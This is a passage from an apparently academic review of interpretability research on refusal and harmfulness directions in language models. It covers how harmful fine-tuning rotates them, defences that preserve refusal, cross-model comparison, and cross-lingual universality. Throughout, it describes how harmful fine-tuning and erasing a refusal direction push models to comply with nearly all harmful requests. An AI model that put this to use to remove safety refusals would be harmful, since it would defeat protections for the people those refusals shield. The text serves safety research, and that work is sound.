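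Most of the conflict disappears when three questions are separated: whether the hidden states still contain information about harm, whether that information still lies along the same direction, and whether it still leads to refusal. Fine-tuning preserves the information best and breaks its link to refusal most easily. It also moves the direction, although part of that movement may come from the loss of refusal rather than from a change in how the model represents harm.

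### Fixed and refitted detectors

A researcher can fit a detector to the original model and apply it unchanged after fine-tuning to test whether the same direction still separates harmful from harmless requests. Fitting a new detector to the fine-tuned model tests only whether some direction separates them, so it can succeed where the original detector fails.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples, each pairing a harmful instruction with a compliant reply. The models began to accept harmful instructions outside this training set, but the average harmfulness score of those instructions stayed almost the same regardless of the number of examples. The researchers report similar results for the refusal representation and conclude that their detector, Latent Guard, can withstand this kind of fine-tuning.

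That conclusion holds only if both of the detector's centres come from the original model, and the main text does not specify whether the researchers recomputed them. If they did, the result shows only that harmful requests still resemble one another more than they resemble harmless ones. The test also covers only harmful instructions, so the scores would have stayed high even if fine-tuning had made the detector useless by moving every hidden state towards the harmful centre.

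The other two studies clearly refitted their directions. Du, Fan and colleagues trained Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 models for ten epochs on a mixture of reasoning problems and general dialogue. At several checkpoints they recomputed the difference between the mean last-token activations for malicious and benign instructions, and measured its cosine similarity to the original direction. The direction drifted throughout training, but most during the first epoch. The drift grew with depth in the Llama models, while in Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers and still strong in the deep ones.

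Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five code-capable models on 300 harmful examples each, then computed harmfulness directions from 48 harmful and 48 benign requests. Fine-tuning rotated the harmfulness direction by 72 degrees in Llama-3.2-3B, 69 degrees in Llama-3.1-8B, and an average of about 44 degrees in the other three models. When they added a defence during training, the average rotation across all five models was 20.4 degrees. They do not state which layer or token position they used, so these angles are hard to compare with the harmfulness score of Zhao and colleagues.

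It is also unclear how much of the rotation is specific to harmfulness. In the distilled models that Tsatsos studied, directions for unrelated properties of the prompt rotated about as much as the safety direction. The 54.4-degree rotation is larger than the 40-degree rotation of moral content in OLMo-3's post-training, but without control directions we can't tell whether the harmfulness direction rotated more than others did.

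### What a rotation of 54.4 degrees costs

Suppose that in the original model the average harmful request scores 10 along the harmfulness direction and the average harmless one scores 0, so a detector's boundary is set at 5. If fine-tuning rotates the difference between the two averages by 54.4 degrees without changing its length, the average harmful request scores 5.8 on the same detector, because the cosine of 54.4 degrees is 0.58. This is still above the boundary, but many individual harmful requests would fall below it. After a rotation of 72 degrees, the average would be 3.1, and the detector would miss most harmful requests.

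Lowering the detector's decision boundary would recover some of the harmful requests it misses, because its ranking of requests degrades less than its scores. Under Tsatsos's formula for rotated probes, the distance a fixed detector measures between harmful and harmless requests is multiplied by the cosine. The last column below gives the resulting AUC, assuming that a refitted detector reaches 0.97.

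| Rotation | Signal a fixed detector keeps | AUC of the fixed detector |
|---|---|---|
| 20.4° (average with the defence) | 94% | 0.96 |
| 54.4° (average without it) | 58% | 0.86 |
| 69° (Llama-3.1-8B without it) | 36% | 0.75 |
| 72° (Llama-3.2-3B without it) | 31% | 0.72 |

These AUCs are predictions. They could be too pessimistic, because the formula underestimated how well the old probes worked in Tsatsos's distilled models. They could also be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the difference vector between harmful and harmless requests keeps its original length.

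### Information about harm after fine-tuning

Tian and colleagues tested whether probes could distinguish harmful requests from benign ones in three of their fine-tuned models. At every layer, they trained one probe on the original model and another on the fine-tuned one, using activations at the last token of 300 harmful and 300 benign requests about computer security. In late layers, the AUC of the probes trained on the fine-tuned models stayed above 0.97. The same three models complied with 97 to 98 percent of a separate set of harmful security requests. The researchers acknowledge that separately trained probes cannot show that the original safety mechanism is intact.

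To comply with a harmful request, a model has to represent what the user wants. Its hidden states must therefore still contain the content from which a probe can recognise harm, which makes the probe's success less surprising. A classifier given only the text might do just as well.

An AUC this close to 1 can also stay high when fine-tuning brings the two groups of requests closer together. If they were originally 4 standard deviations apart and fine-tuning reduced this to 3, the AUC would fall only from 0.998 to 0.983. The distance itself is a more sensitive measure. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare Llama-2-Chat-7B with a version fine-tuned on medical data. At layer 13, harmful and harmless requests were closer together in the medical model along the old refusal direction,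 the refitted one, and a third direction computed from half of the requests and tested on the other half. So even benign fine-tuning can weaken the information at a given layer and token, as well as move it.

### When a refusal begins but does not last

Harmful fine-tuning changes behaviour much more than it changes decodability. In the five models Tian and colleagues studied, the average probability that a reply to a harmful request would open with a refusal phrase fell from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07.

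A fine-tuned model can also keep its opening refusal and still give harmful content. After a different round of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did this for 22 of the 32 requests for which the probability of an initial refusal was above 0.9. A detector at the last token before the reply could register a refusal in all 22 cases, which would correctly predict the opening but not the harmful content that followed.

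Another result suggests that fine-tuning can disconnect refusal from harmfulness without eliminating refusal. The five fine-tuned models complied with about 95 percent of harmful coding requests, yet they fully refused an average of 59 percent of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 4 percent for the original models. This may not generalise, since ordinary fine-tuning made other models refuse fewer harmless requests.

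### Whether the old direction predicts behaviour

If drift in the refusal direction caused the loss of safety, models that kept the old direction should comply with fewer harmful requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested this on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned each model on three tasks in succession: code generation, summaries of German-language text and science questions. In some versions they mixed in 500 safety examples, of which 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal and 150 paired a harmless request with a helpful answer. The full training loss was

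$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, L_{\text{imitate}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{match}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the model learns to imitate the replies in the safety examples, a method labelled "replay" in the table below. With $\alpha = 1$, it learns to match the original model's scores for each possible next token in those replies. This method, distillation, keeps the model close to its original behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was safe.

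After training, the researchers recomputed the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests at one fixed layer and token for each model. They then erased this new direction and counted how many refusals of harmful requests disappeared. The table gives averages over three task orders.

| Model and training | Cosine with old direction | Harmful compliance | Refusals removed by erasing the new direction |
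|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1 | 52.1% | 42% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | −29% |
| Mistral, replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 19% |
| Mistral, distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 32% |
| Mistral, both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 30% |
| Llama, original | 1 | 5.8% | 69% |
| Llama, tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
| Llama, replay | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Llama, distillation | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |
| Llama, both | 0.992 | 1.4% | 54% |

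Similarity to the old direction is not a general measure of safety. In Mistral, training on the tasks alone and training with replay rotated the direction by nearly the same amount, but harmful compliance was 69.6 percent after training on the tasks alone and 1.0 percent after training with replay. With replay, Mistral also refused 66 percent of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 13 percent.

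Among the versions in the table that did not imitate any refusals, those with a larger rotation complied more in both models. Drift might therefore be a useful warning sign when the training data contains no safety examples, but two models are too few to establish this.

The last column separates two ways in which refusal can change. Llama refused 97 percent of harmful requests originally and 64 percent after training on the tasks alone. Erasing the new direction still removed about two thirds of the refusals that remained, almost the same share as before. The direction continued to control refusal in Llama, but fewer harmful requests triggered it. After replay the model refused everything harmful, and erasure removed only 6 percent of those refusals. Replay may have taught Llama to refuse by other routes, or made the refusal signal so strong that losing one component no longer mattered.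 The researchers also kept the layer and token fixed, so a direction from elsewhere in the network might have controlled more of the refusals. (The −29 percent for Mistral means that refusals increased after erasure, but from a base of only 15 percent of requests.)

Llama's refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous fell even more steeply, from 72 to 11 percent. Training on ordinary tasks seems to have made it refuse less in general, without clearly making it worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Mistral's behaviour did become less discriminating. Its refusals fell from 72 to 15 percent for harmful requests and from 13 to 4 percent for harmless ones.

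A dataset's effect on refusal also depends on which tasks the model was trained on earlier. Llama's harmful compliance rose only to 10.4 percent when science questions came first, but it averaged 47.7 percent at the end when they came last.

### Losing refusal can look like rotation

A refusal direction recomputed after fine-tuning can rotate even if the model still represents harmfulness and refusal along the same axes as before. Du, Fan and colleagues and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado computed their refusal directions by comparing harmful with harmless requests, which can capture harmfulness and refusal together. Suppose that harmfulness contributes 3 units to the difference and refusal contributes 4 along a perpendicular axis, so the direction is (3, 4). If fine-tuning stops the model from refusing but leaves harmfulness alone, the difference becomes (3, 0). Its cosine with the old direction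 is 0.6, which a researcher would report as a rotation of 53 degrees.

In this example, a fixed detector along the harmfulness axis would keep its full signal, while the signal from one along the old mixed direction would fall from 5 to 1.8. This could explain why a harmfulness score read at the last instruction token stayed constant in one study while a direction rotated by more than 50 degrees in another. The explanation would hold only if the rotated direction came from a token where refusal contributes, such as the last one before the reply.

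When a direction only loses a component perpendicular to the rest, its length shrinks by a factor equal to the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions, as in the example, where it falls from 5 to 3. The models that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained on the tasks alone fit this pattern closely. The length fell to 0.72 of its original value in Mistral, where the cosine was 0.74, and to 0.88 in Llama, where the cosine was 0.89. After replay, the lengths were well above the cosines, at 0.84 of the original in Mistral and 0.91 in Llama, with cosines of 0.72 and 0.83, so training with replay must have added something new to the direction.

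The match could be a coincidence, since it comes from only one layer in each of two models, and other combinations of changes could produce the same numbers. But it suggests that ordinary fine-tuning mainly removed part of the old difference between harmful and harmless requests. The angle alone understates the loss for a fixed detector, because the detector's signal also depends on the length. Multiplying length by cosine shows that about 53 percent of the original difference remained along the old direction in Mistral and 78 percent in Llama.

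### Whether the old direction still works

Chhabra and colleagues asked whether the original model's refusal direction could restore refusals in fine-tuned models. They studied versions of Llama-2-Chat-7B adapted to medicine, law and finance, and versions of Gemma 2 9B adapted to medicine and finance. Their method edits the weights of one layer so that its output $h$ becomes

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r \cdot \Pi h)\, r$$

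where $r$ is the old direction, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the output that is most active on harmful requests. The edit amplifies a component that is already there. If the fine-tuned model no longer produced anything along the old direction, the term in brackets would be zero and the edit would do nothing.

The edit reduced compliance with harmful requests containing adversarial strings in all five models, from 66 to 1 percent in the best case and from 62 to 47 percent in the worst. Refusals of ordinary requests changed by only 0.2 percentage points on average. At least some of the old direction therefore survives in these models and still affects later layers. However, the researchers did not include a random direction in their comparison, and they adjusted the edit's strength separately for each model.

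In the medical Llama model, a simpler version of the edit without $\Pi$ worked better with the old direction than with the refitted one. Without any edit, the model complied with 31 percent of requests containing adversarial strings, compared with 25 percent using the refitted direction and 4 percent using the old one. On a test that changed the sampling settings and left out the chat template, the figures were 18.4, 16.4 and 10.8 percent. Two further tests had almost no room for improvement because the model already complied with at most 1.4 percent of the requests.

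The old direction's advantage may come from token position, rather than from its being the better representation of refusal after fine-tuning. The most effective direction came from the last token of the prompt in the original model and the fifth from last in the medical one, so the comparison also involves two token positions. Chhabra and colleagues trace the advantage to the last token, where the edit distinguished harmful from harmless requests much better along the old direction than along the new one.

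They also looked for the source of the weaker refusal signal. On harmful requests, layer 13 added about a quarter less along each direction in the medical model. Almost none of the drop came from changes to that layer's own weights, so it must have come from changes in what earlier layers passed to it. This agrees with Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Llama result, where the direction still controlled refusal but fewer requests triggered it.

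### Three accounts of the damage

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) distinguish three processes that could weaken refusal during fine-tuning. They start from a region of several refusal directions, like the cones of Wollschläger and colleagues, and write its $k$ perpendicular directions as the columns of a matrix $B_0$.

In directional drift, harmful requests stop producing hidden states that lie in the original region. The researchers measure this by the length of the projection, $\lVert B_0^\top h \rVert$, and by how closely the hidden state points towards the region. In geometric distortion, the region itself changes. To detect that, they estimate a new region $B_t$ from the fine-tuned model and compute

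$$\text{drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert B_0^\top B_t \rVert_*$$

where the last term adds up the cosines of the angles between the two regions. The value is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. Task–safety interference concerns the cause of these changes. If learning the new task pushes a hidden state by $\Delta h$, the interference is the share of that push inside the original region:

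$$\text{interference} = \frac{\lVert B_0 B_0^\top \Delta h \rVert}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert}$$

For scale, a push in a random direction would have an interference of about 0.035 with a five-dimensional region in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

In Llama-3.1-8B, ten harmful training examples were enough to worsen all of these measures. The projections shrank, while the drift of the region, the interference and harmful compliance rose. Asif and Amiri conclude that fine-tuning specifically damages the structures behind refusal, rather than only causing general forgetting. The measurements are better evidence that this damage accompanies harmful compliance than that it causes it, because quantities that all change steadily during training will correlate whether or not one causes another.

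Intervening on the geometry is a better test. The study's method, RefusalGuard, freezes the original model and learns small edits to its hidden states, penalizing any part of an edit that falls inside the refusal region. On three collections of harmful requests, it reduced harmful compliance in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B more than the other methods compared. The researchers report compliance close to that of the original models and competitive performance on the new tasks.

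Du, Fan and colleagues used a similar penalty while training the model's own weights:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{l}\sum_{j} \left| r^{l} \cdot h^{l}_{j} - r^{l} \cdot h^{l}_{j,0} \right|$$

Here $r^l$ is the original refusal direction at layer $l$, $h^l_j$ is the current hidden state of the $j$-th reply token, and $h^l_{j,0}$ is that token's hidden state before training. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 0.2, the direction drifted less and the model stayed safer without losing its gains on the task. With $\alpha$ at 1 or 2, the model became safer still but learned the task less well. The improved version applies the penalty most strongly early in training, when the drift is fastest, and adds about 1,000 safety examples. Those examples could improve refusal even without the penalty.

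Both defences indicate that protecting the old geometry can protect refusal. The old geometry is not necessary for refusal, however, since Mistral complied least with harmful requests after replay, when its direction had moved furthest. Preserving the direction also does not make an unsafe model safe. Distillation left Mistral's direction almost unchanged, and its harmful compliance stayed close to its starting level, at 46.7 percent.

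SafeHold, the defence of Tian and colleagues, repeatedly gives the model eight fixed harmful requests during fine-tuning. One loss term keeps the probabilities for the first word of the reply close to the original model's, and another trains the model on a complete refusal. Across five models and three collections, average compliance with harmful requests was 52 percent in the original models, 95 percent after fine-tuning without SafeHold and 23 percent after fine-tuning with it. SafeHold does not constrain hidden states, so the smaller rotation of 20.4 degrees was a by-product and could as easily be a consequence of continued refusal as its cause.

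Tian and colleagues also tracked neurons (single units inside the MLPs) that were more active on harmful requests. Harmful fine-tuning reduced the activity of 44 to 55 percent of these neurons. The researchers describe this as extensive suppression, but random increases and decreases would also lower the activity of about half. Of the neurons that had become less active, 63 to 77 percent were more active with the defence than without it. Some of that recovery is expected because the researchers selected these neurons for their low values in the undefended model.

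Removing parts of the defence gave a clearer result. Average compliance was 72 percent with only the term for the first word, 62 percent when training also included the first word of the refusal, and 23 percent when it included the whole refusal.

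## How far the representations agree across model families, languages and sizes

A fine-tuned model keeps the architecture of its original, so researchers can apply the original's directions to it unchanged. Directions can't be transferred this way between models from different developers. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers and Qwen2.5-7B uses 3,584, so the cosine similarity between their directions is undefined. Even when two models use the same number of dimensions, the twelfth number in one has no particular relation to the twelfth in the other.

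Researchers can mean three things when they say that representations of a concept such as harmfulness agree across models. They may mean that the same procedure finds a working direction for the concept in each model, that a map fitted between two models converts one model's direction into the other's, or that the concept plays the same role in both models' decisions.

The best-documented agreement across models is that the same procedure works in many of them, but this is also the least informative kind of agreement. Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 chat models, and Chua and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in five families. But subtracting one average activation from another always produces a direction. Interventions can show that this direction controls refusal in its own model, but not that it represents the same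 thing as the corresponding direction in another model. The procedure would succeed in both models even if one refused because of alarming words and the other because of likely consequences.

### Comparing models without shared coordinates

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models without matching their numbers. Researchers run the same texts through both models and subtract each model's average hidden state. They then list how similar every pair of texts is within each model, and compare the two lists. With $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the centred hidden states of text $i$ in the two models, the usual linear form is

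$$K_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j \qquad L_{ij} = y_i \cdot y_j \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

This is the cosine similarity between the two tables of similarities. Suppose three models process three texts.

| Text | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (2, 0) |
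| 3 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Each text's hidden state in model A is perpendicular to its hidden state in model B, but the texts relate to one another in the same way in both models, so the CKA is 1. In model C the first two texts are swapped, and its CKA with model A is still 0.70. With thousands of texts, random mismatches give values near 0, so a CKA means little without the value for shuffled texts as a comparison.

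CKA summarises agreement in one number but can't map a direction from one model to another. To do that, researchers often fit an orthogonal map, also called a Procrustes map, which may rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' states for the same texts, the map is the orthogonal matrix $R$ that minimises $\lVert XR - Y \rVert$. For example, $R$ could be a quarter turn that takes model A's states exactly onto model B's. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes that the method requires both spaces to have the same number of dimensions and researchers to know which points correspond.

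*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models trained separately, each on a single language. It looked up each text's counterpart in the other model by finding the nearest hidden state. This succeeded 0.2 percent of the time without mapping one model's states onto the other's, and 88.7 percent of the time after one rotation. More flexible maps came closer to the target states on average but retrieved fewer counterparts, possibly because they distorted the angles between states.

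If the map from one model's activations to another's stretches the space, probes and steering vectors must be transferred differently. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and model B's activations are the same as model A's but with the second number doubled. A steering vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 2), but a probe that adds the two numbers, with weights (1, 1), becomes (1, 0.5) because it must undo the doubling to give the same score. The two vectors are identical in model A but have a cosine similarity of 0.8 in model B. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) derives separate rules for transferring each, which coincide when the map is a rotation.

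### User representations in three models

Holmov and colleagues applied both tools to the 128-dimensional user vectors they had extracted from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Within each model the vectors were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.92 to their mean. That mean amounts to a default user. The probes for all three models classify this user as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign, but only "benign" with high confidence. CKA removes the mean first, so it measures only how similarly the models represent users' differences from the default.

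| Pair of models | CKA | Beliefs transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 to Llama | 0.79 | 53% |
| OLMo-3 to Llama | 0.73 | 54% |
| Qwen3 to OLMo-3 | 0.73 | 54% |
| Baseline | 0.01 | 30% |

The average CKA of 0.75 is far above the 0.01 for shuffled conversations, but it could come from agreement on very little. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most. Suppose that 13 percent of the variation in each model lay along one axis on which the models agreed perfectly, and the other 87 percent was unrelated between the models and spread evenly over the remaining 127 dimensions. The CKA would then be

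$$\frac{0.13^2}{0.13^2 + 0.87^2/127} \approx 0.74$$

An obvious candidate for such an axis is the difference between the real chats and the adversarial prompts in the texts. Three models that distinguished these two sources but agreed on nothing else could produce a similar result. The method also trained every model's user vector to answer the same 13 questions about the user, which would encourage agreement. CKA values for chats alone, or for the raw hidden states, would be more informative.

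The transfer test is more demanding because it measures whether particular attributes carry over from one model to another. Holmov and colleagues computed the average user vector for each answer, such as "male" or "low income", and fitted a rotation with a single scaling factor that brought one model's averages as close as possible to the other's. They then took 25,000 to 27,000 cases in which the two models had attributed different values to the user. When they mapped the source model's vector into the target model's space, the target model's probe gave the source model's answer 53 to 54 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a random rotation.

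The test used only cases where the models disagreed, so their shared assumptions can't explain its success. A map that merely reproduced what the target model already represented would have had a transfer rate close to zero. However, the random rotation is a weak baseline, because the fitted rotation used the correct pairing of about 40 answers. If the averages for those answers were equally far apart in each model, a rotation could match them perfectly in any order, including one that paired "male" with "low income". A better test would leave one attribute out when fitting the rotation and try to transfer it. If beliefs about income transferred through a map fitted only on the other attributes, the models would have to arrange their representations of users in a similar way.

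The test also used only the target model's probe to check the mapped vectors. Nobody added them to the target model to see whether its replies changed, and the models respond differently to steering. Steering each model with its own vectors changed its answers about the user's trust in AI and tolerance for AI errors 86 to 100 percent of the time in all three models. For the user's continent, steering succeeded 75 percent of the time in Llama, 32 percent in OLMo-3 and 18 percent in Qwen3. The finding that perceived intent affects refusal comes from Llama alone.

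### Mapping a refusal direction into another architecture

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested how refusal directions mapped from one model to another affect behaviour. It compared transformers, the attention-based design of most current language models, with other designs such as RWKV-6 and Zamba2. The researchers recorded hidden states from a pair of models for the same harmful and harmless prompts, fitted a linear map between them, and used it to carry over the refusal direction. They acknowledge that a flexible map can construct the target model's own refusal direction, so they repeated the test with the map restricted to a rotation. Erasing the rotated direction raised compliance with harmful requests in every non-transformer architecture they tested. Erasing a random direction carried over by the same map had a much smaller effect.

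The choice of texts may matter more here than the flexibility of the map. If a linear map $W$ takes each prompt's state in one model close to its state in the other, it also takes the averages close to each other:

$$W(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}) \approx \mu'_{\text{harmful}} - \mu'_{\text{harmless}}$$

The mapped direction then equals the target's own difference in means by arithmetic, whatever either direction represents. Restricting $W$ to a rotation makes a close fit harder, so success is stronger evidence, but a rotation fitted to harmful and harmless prompts would still be chosen largely to match this difference. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, avoids the problem by fitting its map from a smaller model to a larger sibling on benign inputs only. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* likewise keeps the texts that define a concept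 out of the fitting. With that precaution, a direction can work in the new model only if the concept's place relative to ordinary content is similar in both models. But as that study points out, transfer shows what the direction does in the new model, not that the two representations are identical.

### What refusal depends on in four models

The hardest kind of agreement to establish is that a concept serves the same function in different models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compares four models and finds that they differ in this respect. In OLMo-3, patching showed that refusal depended more on a narrow signal of harm than on broad moral content. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the experiment in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the share of the full effect that each partial replacement reproduced.

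| Model | Refusal: harmfulness direction only | Refusal: moral directions | Judgment: moral directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.54 | about 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

In Llama, moral content affected refusal about as much as it affected judgment. The harmfulness direction alone had a larger effect in Llama than in either of the other models, and the remaining moral directions added to it. Qwen fell between the other two models. Its refusals depended on more than the harmfulness direction, but with only 19 pairs of requests, the gap between refusal and judgment was too uncertain to classify (0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25).

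In GPT-OSS, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.977 with the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token, but Reblitz-Richardson calls this close to tautological because both directions came from overlapping sets of requests. While the model was writing its reasoning, the refusal direction's cosine was 0.49 with harmfulness and 0.13 with the moral content unrelated to harm. This is compatible with refusal depending on harm, as in OLMo-3, but the evidence is only correlational because no one has replaced these components in GPT-OSS to see whether refusal changes.

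A second experiment supports the difference between Llama and OLMo-3. Removing the refusal direction reduced Llama's accuracy on moral judgments from 75 to 60.4 percent, while removing random directions left it at about 74.7 percent. In OLMo-3, accuracy fell only from 75 to 73 percent. If refusal and moral judgment use the same content in Llama, removing the refusal direction might well affect judgment too.

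The choice of layer can make models look different when they aren't. At layer 16, adding harmful content to a request changed Llama's refusal score, but removing it had no consistent effect. OLMo-3 responded to both changes. Reblitz-Richardson first took this for a distinct property of Llama, then found that Llama also responded to both at earlier layers. Llama's refusal was apparently already determined by layer 16, which would explain why removing harmful content had no consistent effect there. At layer 12, the contrast with OLMo-3 was no longer clear. The finding about broad moral content in Llama also comes from layer 12, and the preprint says another researcher might have chosen a different layer.

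Raw hidden states also differ between models in ways unrelated to concepts. One of the 3,584 numbers in each of Qwen's hidden states accounts for 59 percent of their variation, and one number in Llama's accounts for 32 percent, compared with at most 1.4 percent in OLMo-3. A cosine similarity computed in Qwen can therefore mostly reflect that one number. Reblitz-Richardson divided each number by its spread before comparing the models.

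All four models do have one structural feature in common. At the last token before the reply, their hidden states vary in few dimensions. The preprint measures this with the participation ratio, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along each of the main directions of variation:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The ratio would be 15 if the variance were spread evenly over 15 directions and absent from the rest. At this token it was 14.7 in OLMo-3, 8.6 in Qwen, 10.2 in Llama and 12.8 in GPT-OSS. At the words of the text it was above 33 in OLMo-3, Qwen and Llama. When variance is concentrated in so few directions, unrelated vectors are more likely to have a large cosine by chance. Among random directions that vary as OLMo-3's hidden states do at this token, about 5 percent reach a cosine of 0.41, which vectors drawn evenly from the whole space would almost never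 do. The cosines between refusal and judgment in OLMo-3 (0.10) and Qwen (0.32) are therefore well within the range for unrelated directions.

The comparison doesn't explain why the models differ. They come from different developers and vary in size, vocabulary and training for reasoning. Any of these could determine what refusal depends on, and so could the requests that passed the screening in each model.

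### Harmfulness steering in Qwen and Llama

Zhao and colleagues' best evidence for a separate harmfulness direction was that steering along it changed a model's answer about whether a request could cause harm. Reblitz-Richardson ran this kind of test on two other models, and steering flipped 33 percent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter test on Llama, which used vectors of equal length and compared them with random directions, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the claim that harmfulness influences judgment on the Qwen result alone.

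The failure in Llama is surprising because Zhao and colleagues had reported consistent results in the closely related Llama-3. It also contrasts with the patching experiment, where replacing the harmfulness component in Llama reproduced 59 percent of the effect on refusal. Harmfulness may influence Llama's refusals but have little influence on its stated judgments, or the steering may have used an unsuitable layer or strength. For now, the effect of the harmfulness direction on a model's stated judgment is better established in Qwen models than in language models generally.

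### Safety-trained languages

Representations of different languages within one model can be compared directly because every language passes through the same layers and shares their coordinates. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. They call a language safety-aligned when the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9 percent of harmful requests in English and 3.5 percent in German, but 29.2 percent in Korean and 82.9 percent in Yoruba.

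Erasing the English refusal direction sharply raised compliance in the other languages, in models from four families. Erasing directions from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, bringing compliance close to or above 90 percent in all the safety-aligned languages in the three models tested this way. Steering along the English direction instead reduced Gemma 2 9B's compliance to zero in most languages and from 58 to 28 percent in Yoruba. The directions for different languages were also nearly parallel at the layer and token where the researchers extracted them.

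This is strong evidence that one mechanism controls refusal in many languages, because erasing a direction would have little effect on refusals that depended on something else. The parallel directions are weaker evidence, because every language's direction comes from translations of the same English prompts. Any other difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as topic or length, is therefore also the same in every language.

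If the languages have a common mechanism for refusal, something else must explain why models refuse less in some of them. Wang and colleagues propose that the models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measure this with the silhouette score. For each hidden state, $a$ is the average distance to others in its own group and $b$ is the average distance to the other group:

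$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A state at an average distance of 6 from its own group and 10 from the other scores 0.4. In Llama, separation was clearest in English, with an average score of 0.50, followed by Yoruba (0.32), Thai (0.24), Chinese (0.23) and German (0.22). Yoruba scored higher than German, yet Llama refused few harmful requests in Yoruba and nearly all in German, so the score alone doesn't predict where refusal will fail. The researchers attribute Yoruba's score to groups that are tightly packed but close to each other.

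### Bashkir, Tajik and Belarusian

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little training data by most standards. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse after a direction from each language was erased.

| Source of erased direction | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
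|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The model already answered most Bashkir and Tajik requests, which left little room for an increase. Ivanova therefore computes the share of the remaining room that each erasure used up:

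$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

This is 0 for the Tajik direction on Tajik requests and −1.30 for the Bashkir direction on Bashkir requests. Ivanova concludes that directions from these two languages don't reliably control refusal in any language, and that universality holds only for languages in which the model is at least partly safety-aligned.

The conclusion is right about English and Belarusian but too broad for the other languages. Erasing the Tajik direction raised compliance with Belarusian requests from 24.7 to 71.9 percent, which is 63 percent of the largest possible increase. Erasing the Bashkir direction clearly increased refusals of Bashkir requests, when it should have reduced them. Without a comparison to random directions, it is hard to say whether these effects are specific to refusal or come from disturbing the model in general.

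Most of the few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik seem to depend on the same direction as English refusals, so the failures also don't show that these languages have a separate refusal mechanism. Erasing the English direction produced about 80 percent of the possible increase in compliance in Bashkir and 90 percent in Tajik. Steering along it lowered compliance from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik. The model can refuse in both languages, but harmful requests in them rarely trigger a refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found something similar in fine-tuned Llama, where the direction still controlled refusal but fewer requests activated it.

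This also suggests why the Bashkir direction works so poorly. If the model answers 88 percent of harmful requests, comparing harmful with harmless requests mostly compares two sets of accepted requests, so the difference contains little refusal. At layer 30, which Ivanova used, the Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English one. The Bashkir and English directions were most similar around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik and English directions around layers 20 to 25. These languages therefore share some information with English, but a procedure tuned to English uses the wrong layer to find it.

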